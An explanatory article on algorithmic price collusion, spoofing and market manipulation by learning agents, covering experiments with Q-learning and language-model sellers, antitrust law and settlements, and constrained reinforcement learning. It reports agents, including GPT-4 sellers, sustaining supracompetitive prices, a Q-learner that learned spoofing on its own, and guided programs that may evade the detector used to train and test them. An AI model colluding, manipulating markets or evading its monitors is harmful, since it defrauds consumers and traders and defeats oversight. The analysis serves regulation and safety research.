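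The audit kept the discount factor at 0.95, so it does not address this point. But as the 2020 paper acknowledges, the discount factor affects how quickly a program learns as well as how patient it is, and learning speed could influence prices without any threat. For now, the audit provides the better evidence about what the settled policies would deter, but the effect of patience is still a reason to think that future losses played some part in forming them.

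*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* offers an explanation for why pricing programs miss profitable departures. As random choices become rarer, the programs spend nearly all their time close to their usual prices and rarely update the rest of the table. A seller never tries the sequence of prices that would beat its rival, so its estimate of that sequence stays too low. If this is right, giving the programs more prices should weaken coordination, because the same amount of experience has to cover more situations. The audit found this pattern. The index in this test fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. Calvano and colleagues found a much smaller decline. Their profit index was still 0.70 with 100 prices, although they let the programs run until they settled.

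Newer algorithms don't settle the question, because they can reach high prices with or without learning to punish price cuts. Frick's programs, which learned to punish price cuts in only some runs, update their estimates for similar prices together instead of one table entry at a time. He also mentions another common algorithm that gained more than 80% of the extra monopoly profit in about 5,000 rounds, but by charging high prices unconditionally. The speed matters because critics had dismissed the original experiment as too slow for real markets. At one round per hour, Frick's 50,000 rounds would take about six years, and a million rounds more than a century.

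### Electricity markets

Threats and high prices can also occur separately in markets with more structure. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated a market in which four power producers learn how much to charge. They created 18 versions, varying demand, cost differences and power line limits, and studied three of the most suspicious more closely.

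In each of the three markets, they forced one producer to go after immediate profit. In two, its competitors lowered their bids, which hurt the producer that had deviated, and later raised them again. In the third, competitors did not respond this way and the producer kept its gains. Prices in that market were also well above the level that bids at cost would have produced, but this was more likely because congested power lines shielded some producers from competition.

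The researchers then retrained the producers with very little memory or concern for the future. The punishments disappeared from the two markets where they had appeared, but bids did not systematically fall. The power lines were still congested, so high bids could be profitable even for a producer that expected no reaction. These results need some caution because the software that guided training could use information about the whole market, so the producers did not learn entirely independently.

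### Sellers that already know about price wars

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they need no long training in a particular market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of sellers based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in essentially the same market as Calvano and colleagues. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, a seller received up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It received no formula for demand, and nobody told it that its competitor was a computer program. The sellers could communicate only through their prices.

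Fish and colleagues gave pricing agents the main instruction to maximise long-run profit, then compared two endings to the prompt. One repeated that the seller "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged the seller to experiment and told it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentioned coordination or retaliation. Over 21 runs with each ending, both led to prices above the competitive level, but the ending about profitability led to much higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. When asked, sellers given that ending said that a lower price sells more, so the difference did not come from missing information.

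Fish and colleagues tried to make the sellers less patient by telling them that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. Price wars even came up more often in the sellers' notes, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future.

To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers went back to early rounds of completed runs and replaced a seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised prices modestly, by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about as much. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars.

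The evidence that these sellers punish each other is weaker. Under the ending that produced the highest prices, a seller whose rival had charged 10 cents less in the previous round charged about 1 cent less itself. Under the other ending, the response was a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with reward and punishment, but a competitive seller also tends to lower its price when a rival becomes cheaper. They did not calculate whether a price cut would have been profitable, which was the most important test in the dispute over Q-learning.

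More capable models also set high prices. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the ending about profitability. The average price was 1.79, or about 0.7 on the price index, but average profit was only about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The team also reports that, in a follow-up study, models from Anthropic and Google charged supracompetitive prices to varying degrees.

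In some simulations, sellers can communicate by means other than prices. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs with its vending simulation, Vending-Bench, in which language models did so to collude. This is closer to an explicit agreement than to tacit collusion, because it leaves messages that an investigator could find.

### What a rule against threats would miss

Suppose a regulator forbids any policy that makes departures from a high price unprofitable, and tests for it by forcing a price cut. In the audited market, the verdict would depend on which departure the regulator tried, even though customers would be paying the same high prices either way. A single-round cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, so most would fail. If the regulator instead calculated the best plan for each seller, nearly all would pass, because at least one seller could profit from departing in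 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs.

Removing the threats would not necessarily lower prices either. When the electricity producers lost the ability to punish, their bids stayed roughly the same. Similarly, according to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion became *more* robust to a change of partner when each Q-learning program remembered only its own last price. Once frozen, such a program cannot respond to a rival's price cut, so a training penalty on retaliation would have nothing to penalize.

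Testing each program separately has a different weakness. The audited programs had an average collusion index of 0.155 against nine scripted opponents, so an inspector might well have approved them, but their index reached 0.67 with the partners they had trained with. The high price depended on both programs in the pair, so no test of one program with an unfamiliar opponent would have revealed it.

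A regulator could instead break up the pairs, for instance by requiring firms to replace or retrain their software periodically. This would work well against programs that have stopped learning, but those that keep learning can settle on high prices again. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had not trained together and let them keep learning, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

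Separating the pairs may not help even briefly when the sellers are language models. The GPT-4 sellers had no shared training in the market, and each run paired two that had never competed before, yet prices were above the competitive level even when the two had different instructions. Much of what kept prices high was therefore present in the sellers before they met, including a tendency to avoid starting price wars, which a rule against retaliation would not address.

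## How does the law forbid conduct when no single act is wrong?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing since 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts interpret this as requiring an agreement between competitors. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) explains that communication leads to collusion, which leads to high prices. Only the communication is illegal. Two petrol stations may lawfully charge prices above the competitive level, and even maintain them by punishing each other's price cuts, as long as they reached those prices without communicating.

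The courts' definitions of an agreement seem broad enough to cover the stations, but the rules of evidence narrow them in practice. The Supreme Court has described an agreement as a "meeting of minds" and as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Two sellers who each hold a price of 8 because they expect the other to hold it arguably have both. But a plaintiff must produce evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the sellers acted independently, and Harrington observes that successful plaintiffs have almost always shown some overt act of communication.

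Very little communication can be enough to establish a conspiracy. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) recounts *Interstate Circuit* (1939), in which a Texas cinema company wrote to film distributors demanding higher admission prices at second-run cinemas. The letter listed all its recipients, so each distributor could see that the others had received the same demand. Each stood to gain only if the others complied too. They complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had promised each other anything.

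### Can a court order a seller to ignore its rivals?

Donald Turner, a law professor, argued in 1962 that courts should not treat tacit collusion as an illegal conspiracy. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that they should. Both accepted that sellers can agree without words. Posner compared a price rise to a newspaper advertisement offering $10 for a lost dog. Whoever returns the dog accepts the offer without replying to it, much as a rival does by matching a price rise. As Sethi explains, Turner and Posner disagreed about the consequences of a ban.

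Turner argued that a seller with few rivals behaves just as rationally as one with many. Both choose the most profitable price given the facts, including how rivals will react. Suppose one of a hundred equal sellers cuts its price and doubles its sales. Each rival loses about 1% of its business and may not bother to respond. With only three sellers, each rival loses half and has to respond. A court that told the seller to ignore its rivals' reactions would be demanding irrational behavior, and a court that set the price itself would become a price regulator. Turner preferred to break up concentrated industries.

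Posner replied that having few sellers makes high prices possible but not inevitable. One seller has to raise its price, another has to follow, and both have to keep passing up profitable price cuts. Because these are choices, a penalty can deter them, and a court can impose one without deciding the right price, as it does when it punishes a cartel.

The two sellers with a cost of 2 each earn 30 a week at a price of 8 and 24 at a price of 6. If charging 8 carries an expected penalty of 10 a week, each keeps only 20 at that price and does better to compete by charging 6. But the same penalty would also push the innocent sellers with a cost of 4 to charge 6, because they earn 12 at that price and would keep only 10 of the 20 they earn at 8. Posner's remedy therefore depends on courts telling the two markets apart, which they can't do from the price record alone.

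The courts sided with Turner. In 2010 Posner himself, by then an appeals judge, wrote that Section 1 "does not require sellers to compete; it just forbids their agreeing" not to compete.

The best-known statement of the problem comes from a dispute over pipe couplings, *Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988). Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, conceded that such pricing is undesirable. But he asked, in a passage that Harrington quotes, how a court could make a seller choose a price "without regard to the likely reactions" of its rivals. The argument behind the question runs as follows:

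1. A ban on tacit collusion works only if a court can tell a seller what to do differently.
2. Tacit collusion consists in setting prices with rivals' reactions in mind.
3. The court would therefore have to order sellers to disregard those reactions, or else set the prices itself.
4. A seller with few rivals cannot disregard their reactions and still compete sensibly, and courts are bad at setting prices.
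5. The law should therefore leave tacit collusion alone and forbid something that sellers can avoid, such as discussing prices.

The weakest step is the claim that tacit collusion means anticipating rivals' reactions. Harrington defines collusion more narrowly, as rewarding rivals for high prices and punishing them for low ones. A seller can consider how its rivals will respond without threatening them, so a court could in principle ban such threats without banning forethought. Harrington attributes the courts' reluctance to the difficulty of proving a pricing strategy that exists only in a manager's head.

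### An offence defined by intent

The law on market manipulation avoids Breyer's difficulty by making the trader's state of mind part of the offence. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress banned spoofing on futures markets, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. The same sequence of orders and cancellations can therefore be legal or illegal, depending on what the trader intended when placing the orders.

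Traders can easily obey this rule by not placing orders they wouldn't want filled, and they can still cancel when news arrives. A rule based on intent wouldn't work for pricing. A seller who raises its price hoping that a rival will follow intends exactly the result that competition law exists to prevent, yet Posner's 2010 opinion confirms that this is lawful if the two haven't communicated. Honest sellers also have good reason to charge high prices when their costs are high, whereas an order placed with the intent to cancel has almost no honest use.

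Investigators still need the pattern to prove intent. Under its 2013 guidance, the futures regulator looks at the market context, the trader's pattern of activity and how often the trader's orders fill. Reckless trading isn't spoofing under the guidance, and neither is cancelling an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade.

Using software is no defence when a person designed the trick. Michael Coscia, the first trader convicted under the 2010 ban, used programs that placed large orders on one side of the market and quickly withdrew them. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the programs to act like a decoy, which gave the jury direct evidence of his purpose.

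Byrd's simulated trading program, which began spoofing because it was profitable, is a much harder case. Its orders and cancellations might look just like Coscia's, but the statute applies to persons, and its designer asked only for profit. A designer who should have foreseen the result was at most reckless, and recklessness is not enough for spoofing under the guidance. If the operator left the program running after someone pointed out the cancellations, that would look much more like intent, but whatever happened before the warning would not count as spoofing. The regulator might still have a case under its separate rule against manipulative schemes, which covers reckless conduct.

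An agent's instructions may not reveal much either. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had two firms run by Google's Gemini choose how much of each of two products to make. When prompted to dominate their competitor, the firms took five rounds to specialise even partially. When prompted only to make efficient decisions, they divided the products between them after two. The demonstration was small, with ten rounds per prompt, but an investigator reading the efficiency prompt would find no plan to divide the market.

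A regulator could instead treat intent as a property of the program's policy. An inspector would freeze the program just after it placed a buy order, then simulate a seller approaching that price. A program whose policy is to buy the shares would let the order fill, while a spoofing program would move it to avoid a trade. A legitimate program might also withdraw its order if a large seller appeared and the price seemed about to drop, so the test would sometimes give the wrong result. Still, the inspector could determine by experiment what the program would do, without having to establish a state of mind.

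### Removing the conditions for the pattern

A rule can avoid the questions of agreement and intent by removing the conditions in which the pattern develops. The RealPage settlement is the main American example. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage's software used landlords' confidential data on applications, leases and occupancy to recommend rents to their competitors. The software also had "guardrails" that overrode its ordinary calculations in ways that tended to push rents up. The settlement, filed in November 2025, restricts both the data and the features:

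- With narrow exceptions, the software may not use competing properties' confidential data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- RealPage may not impede landlords who want to reject a recommendation, and any limits on price changes must treat increases and decreases alike.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension.

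Under its federal settlement, RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported with the Associated Press. The court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). In a separate class action by renters, property owners and managers agreed to 26 settlements worth $141.8 million, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states is still pressing its claims against RealPage.

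The settlement still lets the software use anything the public can see. The Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' market reached high prices using only past prices and their own profits, so separate programs of that kind could comply with all the data limits.

Local and state laws on rent-setting software differ on whether they cover the use of public data. San Francisco's 2024 ordinance bans such software if it uses competitors' nonpublic data. New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, has no exemption for public data. It was the first such law passed by a state, according to Multifamily Dive (2026). Newsday reported, when RealPage sued to block the law, that it covers software that recommends rents, occupancy levels or lease terms.

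On 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked, on free speech grounds, the provision of New York's law that stops landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of coordinating software. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, explains that the judge treated a recommended rent as commercial speech, which a state may restrict only if the law reasonably fits its goals. The judge called the decision a "close call". New York had argued that it was regulating conduct, because landlords who follow a common adviser form a hub-and-spoke arrangement, according to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026). Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that the state has asked the court to reconsider and that RealPage opposes the request. If the ruling stands, legislators who try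 to close the gap for public data will have to justify the extra breadth.

California law stays closer to the traditional requirement. Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data, in any industry. Using one is illegal only as part of a conspiracy or when a firm coerces another into adopting the recommended price. The bill's larger effect may be that plaintiffs suing under California's antitrust law no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. Terziev and Gulker (2026), in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, object that fragmented and vague legislation leaves firms unsure how to avoid penalties.

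The CMA, the UK competition authority, can open a market investigation and remedy coordination between pricing programs without establishing whether the firms reached any understanding. The ban on cartels, by contrast, covers programs that merely react predictably to each other's prices only if the conduct amounts to an agreement or a "concerted practice". In March 2026 the CMA warned that firms can break the law by exchanging confidential information through a shared algorithm, even indirectly.

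Its predecessor used this power in the cement market in 2014. After finding coordination among the three main producers, it ordered one to sell a plant and stopped suppliers from sending customers general letters announcing price rises. These remedies changed how many rivals there were and what they could learn about each other, so it did not have to order any cement maker to ignore its rivals. But such remedies apply only to the future, so the firms keep what they have already earned.

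### Prohibiting the program itself

These measures do not cover the case where two firms separately adopt programs that learn to collude from public prices. Harrington argues that US law does not prohibit this, because the managers did not foresee the result and a court is unlikely to find a meeting of minds between programs. In work first published in 2018, he proposes prohibiting pricing algorithms that have certain properties, regardless of anyone's intent.

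The law relies on investigators being able, in principle, to observe a program's strategy, which they cannot do with a person's. Reading the code may be enough for a Q-learning table, while querying the program is more practical for a neural network. A firm could run the same tests to find out in advance whether it was complying. However, a program that keeps learning may have changed since it set the suspicious prices.

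Choosing the forbidden properties is harder. In a toy market with two prices and constant demand, Harrington would ban any program whose price depends on a rival's past prices. He does not recommend this for real markets, where those prices help a seller estimate its own demand. He suggests judging any proposed ban by a ratio:

likelihood ratio = (chance that the ban catches a collusive program) / (chance that it catches a competitive program)

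Suppose a ban removes 90% of collusive programs and 10% of competitive ones, a ratio of 9 to 1. If 50 of the 1,000 programs in use are collusive, the ban removes 45 of them and 95 competitive ones, so about two-thirds of the programs it removes are competitive. A narrower ban might have a higher ratio but allow more collusion, which is why Harrington does not recommend simply maximising the ratio.

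Harrington was hopeful because pricing software's useful functions, such as estimating demand and adjusting quickly to market conditions, do not require influencing what rivals charge later. He proposed training programs in simulated markets, looking for properties that appear only alongside high prices, and retraining the programs without those properties. The 2026 audit of Q-learning programs makes his proposal look more difficult, because the programs had no consistent way of responding to a rival and many might not count as collusive under his definition.

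Sethi argues that the Sherman Act already covers such programs because adopting a collusive algorithm is an avoidable step that turns lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful "tacit agreement". A court could test a self-taught program in a simulation to see whether it develops rewards and punishments. As evidence that this would work, Sethi cites the forced price cut in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, but the audit found that a program that survives a forced price cut does not necessarily deter other departures.

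Shared software may be easier to test for collusion. If firms have agreed to adopt a common algorithm, its prices should rise as more firms join, and adopters should charge more on average than other firms, according to research by Harrington described in Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*.

American courts have so far been cautious. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), an appeals court held that competing hotels do not make an agreement merely by subscribing to the same price-recommendation service, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Harrington suggested using a different statute, the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" without requiring an agreement. But Sethi notes that a court in a case about an Amazon pricing algorithm held that the act covers such conduct by a single firm only with proof of anticompetitive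 intent. Requiring intent raises the same difficulty as in the case of the self-taught spoofing program.

### A flat ban or a case-by-case test?

US antitrust law uses both flat bans and case-by-case assessment. Price-fixing by agreement is illegal *per se*, meaning a court will not hear the defence that the prices were reasonable. For most other restraints, judges apply the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show harm to competition, the defendant may then point to benefits, and the plaintiff may answer that a less harmful method would achieve them too. Sethi cites research finding that courts dismissed 97% of cases under the full version of this test at the first stage because the plaintiff failed to show harm. Harrington favours a flat ban on collusive algorithms but would use further research to decide how much to leave to case-by-case assessment.

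A flat ban suits software because a designer can build it in as a constraint and test for it before release. A pricing program cannot predict, each time it sets a price, how a judge would weigh the harm against the benefits. The use of competitors' confidential data is a good candidate for a flat ban because a landlord can set rents without seeing a competitor's leases. The details still depend on the industry. The Department of Justice says that limits on data require "industry- and fact-specific analysis", and the 12-month rule makes sense for apartments because most leases last a year.

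Responses to a rival's price are poorly suited to a flat ban, because nobody has found a property that distinguishes punishment from competition reliably enough. A case-by-case test could ask whether a price cut would have been worthwhile even if it had no effect on the rival's later prices. That test would protect an honest seller who matches a cheaper competitor, but it would deter very little collusion if plaintiffs failed as often as they have under the rule of reason.

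## Can agents be trained to avoid a forbidden sequence of actions?

A designer has to express a ban in a form that a learning program can learn from. Ordinary reinforcement learning provides only a reward, so a program that maximises profit will break a rule whenever doing so is profitable. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, called the cost, and trains the program to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the cost below a limit.

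The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, use to compare training methods on simulated robots. It consists of:

- a set of states the program can be in, and a set of actions it can take
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
- a reward and a cost for each action in each state
- a limit on the total cost

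The program then has to find the policy that solves this problem:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ limit

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the program got there. The cost also ignores that history, which is a problem for offences like spoofing that consist of a sequence of actions.

### Putting a price on violations

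The most common way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price. The program trains on a single score, reward − λ × cost, where the multiplier λ is the amount of reward that one unit of cost takes away. Training repeats three steps:

1. Improve the program's policy for a while with λ fixed.
2. Measure how much cost the policy now incurs.
3. Raise λ if the cost is over the limit and lower it if the cost is under, but never below zero.

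The third step uses a simple formula:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured cost − limit)

Suppose a trading program earns 20 on a day when it trades honestly and 33 on a day when it spoofs. Each day of spoofing counts as one violation, the limit is an average of 0.25 violations a day, and the step size is 8. When λ is 0, the program spoofs, so λ rises by 8 × 0.75 = 6. It spoofs again when λ is 6 and when λ is 12, because spoofing is still worth 27 and then 21 after subtracting λ. When λ reaches 18, spoofing is worth only 15, so the program trades honestly. Each honest day lowers λ by 2, so after three of them λ is back at 12 and the program spoofs again.

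Real training changes the policy more gradually, but the cost can still swing above and below the limit. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) tested a standard Lagrangian method on eight simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. Although the method had access to the true costs, its average cost ended at 28 or 29 in three tasks.

A more basic problem is that the trading program spoofs one day in four, which is exactly what the limit allows. A limit on expected cost permits some amount of the behavior, so it suits fuel use better than fraud. Setting the limit to zero would stop the spoofing here, because honest days would no longer lower λ, which would climb to 16 and stay there.

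A zero limit works only if the program can always avoid the cost. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) requires safety at every step instead of on average. Li and Azizan point out that some states make a later violation inevitable. A car may not have hit anything yet but be going too fast to stop. Their method learns to identify the states from which a program can stay safe indefinitely. It maximizes reward within those states and minimizes violations everywhere else. A zero limit also fails when the cost comes from an imperfect detector, since honest behavior will sometimes score slightly above zero.

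### When the order of the actions matters

A cost for each action in each state cannot capture spoofing if the state leaves out what the program did earlier. Byrd's eight events, a purchase, three buy orders, a sale and three cancellations, look like spoofing in that order but not in another. If the state records only current prices and those stay the same, both orders have the same total cost:

cost of buying + 3 × cost of placing an order + cost of selling + 3 × cost of cancelling

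No choice of numbers can penalise one order and spare the other.

Adding memory to the state solves this. Suppose the state includes a flag that switches on when the program sells while it has buy orders standing, and each cancellation carries a penalty of 1 while the flag is on. The spoofing sequence then gets a total penalty of 3. In the innocent sequence, the program cancels its only buy order before it sells, so the flag stays off and the penalty is 0. The program also needs the flag as an input, or it can't learn when cancelling is penalized.

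In the same way, a designer can turn any rule about the last 20 actions into a cost per step by storing those 20 actions in the state. But if each action is one of four kinds (placing or cancelling a buy or sell order), there are about 1.1 trillion possible sequences. That is far too many for a Q-learning table, so researchers use neural networks to condense the history into a short summary.

The flag is also a poor definition of spoofing. A spoofer could avoid being flagged by cancelling just before selling, and an honest trader might be flagged for selling and then cancelling because of bad news. Designers often have examples of an offence but no precise definition of it.

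### Learning the rule from examples

When no formula describes the forbidden behavior, a designer can train a recogniser, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell forbidden behavior from acceptable behavior. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, used a neural network that updates its summary of the history after every step. The network scores each step, and the scores add up to an estimate of whether the whole run is safe, so the Lagrangian method can treat them as costs.

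The experiments used simulated robots and vehicles. One rule limited a robot's average speed over the last 50 steps. Another prohibited a vehicle from spending more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. For each task, the recogniser learned from about 400,000 runs labelled by a script, and it classified 97–99% of runs correctly. The controlling program then learned to follow the rule while still earning good rewards. The compliance target allowed it to break the rule in up to 10% of runs.

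When the controlling program couldn't see the summary, it complied less well in three tasks but still did fairly well in most of the others, probably because the current state often contains some information about the past. Low and Kumar also judged compliance by the true rule rather than by the recogniser's output.

*TraCeS* needs even less information about the rule. Someone only has to accept or reject runs, without saying which step was at fault or how much misconduct is too much. After each step, the recogniser estimates the probability that the run has not yet broken the rule. A step that lowers the estimate from 0.9 to 0.45 halves it, so that step gets a penalty of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. A step that leaves the estimate unchanged gets none. The method assumes that later good behavior can't undo a violation, which fits spoofing.

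Low and colleagues also retrain the recogniser as the controlling program changes, because the program starts doing things that were not in the original examples. The average cost stayed below the hidden limit in all eight of the main tasks, none of which involved a market. In some tasks, safety reduced performance. For example, a simulated running robot scored about 2,370, compared with about 3,010 under the Lagrangian method that had the true costs.

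### Byrd's trading program

Byrd had already tried a recogniser on spoofing in 2022. He used a simulated market because public data does not show which orders come from the same trader. Of the other traders, 500 traded at random around a private estimate of the share's value, and 500 traded whenever the price differed from their own estimate. False orders could mislead only the last ten, which were fast traders that predicted price movements from the order book (the list of standing orders).

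Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and divided every trader's record into sequences of 20 actions, producing 2.6 million sequences, about 3% of them from the spoofer. He then trained the detector to score each sequence between 0 and 1. On the fifth of the data he set aside for testing, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing. Its only inputs were whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether that order was to buy or sell.

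He then replaced the spoofer with a Q-learning program that was rewarded for profit, less a small fee for every request to the exchange. Its state was a set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares or had standing orders. It could buy at once, place or refresh buy orders just below the market price, cancel them, sell, or do nothing. This is the program that began spoofing without prompting.

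The crudest remedy was to ban cancelling. Byrd gave another Q-learning program only three actions: buying at once, selling and doing nothing. He also tried two ways of guiding the program with the detector:

- *Reward shaping* reduces the reward for suspicious profits by multiplying them by 1 minus the detector's score. A gain of 1,000 with a score of 0.9 counts as only 100.
- *Action reranking* checks each possible action before the program chooses. It adds the action to the recent history, runs the detector on the result, and makes the action less likely if the score is high.

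Neither is constrained reinforcement learning in the strict sense, because there is no limit to meet and no multiplier that rises if the spoofing continues. The results were as follows:

| Trader | Average detector score | Average profit | Average result for order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest program | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Hand-written spoofer | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
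| Learner without cancelling | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Unconstrained learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Learner with action reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |
| Learner with reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |

The ban eliminated the spoofing but also nearly all of the profit. The guided programs earned about a third as much as the unconstrained one and roughly 50 times as much as the one that couldn't cancel. A ban on cancelling alone might reduce profit less, because the restricted program also couldn't place orders below the market price.

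Reranking did slightly better than reward shaping on both score and profit, possibly because the program's state did not include the 20-action history. With reward shaping, the same action in the same state could therefore earn different rewards depending on history that the program's table could not record. Reranking uses that history directly at every choice.

### Had the guided programs stopped spoofing?

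Byrd concludes that the guided programs made respectable profits without learning to spoof. But the detector that guided their training was also used to test them for spoofing. He acknowledges that the study equates spoofing with a high detector score, and that guidance can inhibit only what the detector recognises. A program would get a low score whether it gave up spoofing or found a version that the detector missed.

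The detector learned only from examples produced by a hand-written spoofer, yet it gave a high score to the strategy that the Q-learning program found by itself, which is some evidence that it could recognise more than those examples. The guided programs also avoided the unconstrained program's occasional huge losses, which Byrd thinks happened when other traders accidentally filled its false orders.

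The order-book traders' losses suggest a less favorable reading. These traders lost about 50 times as much to the guided programs as to the honest ones, and the guided programs earned more than 40% of what the hand-written spoofer did. Some of this profit may have been legitimate, since the guided programs could place standing orders and the honest ones did not. But order-book traders are the ones spoofing exploits, so the guided programs may well still have been misleading them in ways the detector did not flag.

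A better test would score the finished programs with a second detector that was not used in training. Another would freeze a program and check whether it lets a simulated seller fill its buy orders. Byrd recommends using several detectors together, which should make evasion harder. But if all of them are used in training, none can serve as an independent check.

A detector that works in a simulation may also ignore information that is important in a real market. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) studied cryptocurrency exchanges and found that a spoofing model has to consider how far each order is from the best price. Byrd's detector ignored prices entirely. Fabre and Challet also calculated that 31% of the large orders placed over a few days in December 2024 could have spoofed the market, though this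 figure doesn't measure whether the traders intended to do so.

### Manipulation without false orders

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled when spoofing is profitable, but it gave its trader ready-made manipulative actions, while Byrd's program had to assemble the manipulation from ordinary ones. Later research suggests that Byrd's result was not specific to his simulation. *Spoofing and Manipulating* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) derived conditions under which any learning algorithm will learn to manipulate an order book, and found that conditions on Nasdaq, the US stock exchange, are conducive to it. In that model too, the manipulation comes only from performing individual actions in a particular order.

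A program can even manipulate a market without cancelling any orders. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) simulates a market in which a small trade moves the price almost as much as a large one. A trader can push the price up with many small purchases and then sell the shares in fewer, larger trades, which push it down less. The program had to start and finish with no shares, so it could not profit simply from holding a share that happened to rise.

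When prices were moderately volatile, the program found profitable manipulation from limited data. It also did better than a conventional method that knew the correct model of the market but had to estimate its parameters. Neither method succeeded in very volatile markets. A ban on cancelling would not affect this strategy, and a detector trained on the spoofing pattern of orders and cancellations would be unlikely to flag it.

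Researchers have also begun to test controls in combination. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) compares controls on individual orders, using scripted traders, traders that search for ways around the controls, and language models. But it has no external labels of manipulation, so it can't fully solve the problem of independent measurement either.

### Several agents under one limit

Spoofing is visible in one trader's sequence of actions. The two sellers who each charge 8 every week are harder to deal with. A recogniser given only one seller's log receives nothing but 8s, so any rule about the pair has to cover both sellers at once.

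The constrained Markov game extends the model to several agents. Their actions together determine the next state, and each agent has its own costs and limits. In the version Ji and colleagues use, all agents share one reward, and each agent's cost depends only on the state and its own action. This works well for two robots that must each avoid a wall, but it can't express a limit on the average of two prices that sellers choose at the same time, because neither seller's action alone determines that average.

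Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study two players whose combined costs must stay within a shared limit. A stable outcome in this setting is a generalised Nash equilibrium, a set of policies that respects the limit and from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy without breaking the limit. According to *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025), Debreu introduced games of this kind in 1952, and Rosen proved in 1965 that equilibria exist for a broad class of shared limits.

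Suppose a regulator tells the two sellers, who can each charge 6 or 8, that the average of their prices may not exceed 7. Each may then charge 8 only if the other charges 6. Because they choose at the same time, neither knows whether it is allowed to charge 8. In a single week the rule makes no difference, because with a unit cost of 2 both prefer to charge 6 anyway.

If each unit costs 5.75, it matters a great deal. Using the same sales figures as before, the profits are:

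| | B charges 8 | B charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 8** | Not allowed (11.25 each) | A earns 4.50, B earns 2.25 |
| **A charges 6** | A earns 2.25, B earns 4.50 | A earns 1.50, B earns 1.50 |

There are now two generalised Nash equilibria, one in which A charges 6 and one in which B does. The seller charging 6 would rather go back to 8, but the cap forbids it while the other charges 8. The seller charging 8 would lose by cutting its price too. Each therefore wants the other to charge 6, and the cap doesn't determine which of them must. If both charge 8, they break the rule together, and each can say that the other should have cut its price.

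One possible solution is to penalize every agent equally for using up the shared limit. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) does this by assuming a single multiplier for all agents. In the sellers' market, however, no equal penalty for posting a price of 8 makes exactly one seller cut to 6. If the penalty is above 9, both cut to 6, and if it is below 3, both stay at 8. Between 3 and 9, they may both cut or both stay. If they could adjust their prices smoothly, an equal penalty could bring both to 7.

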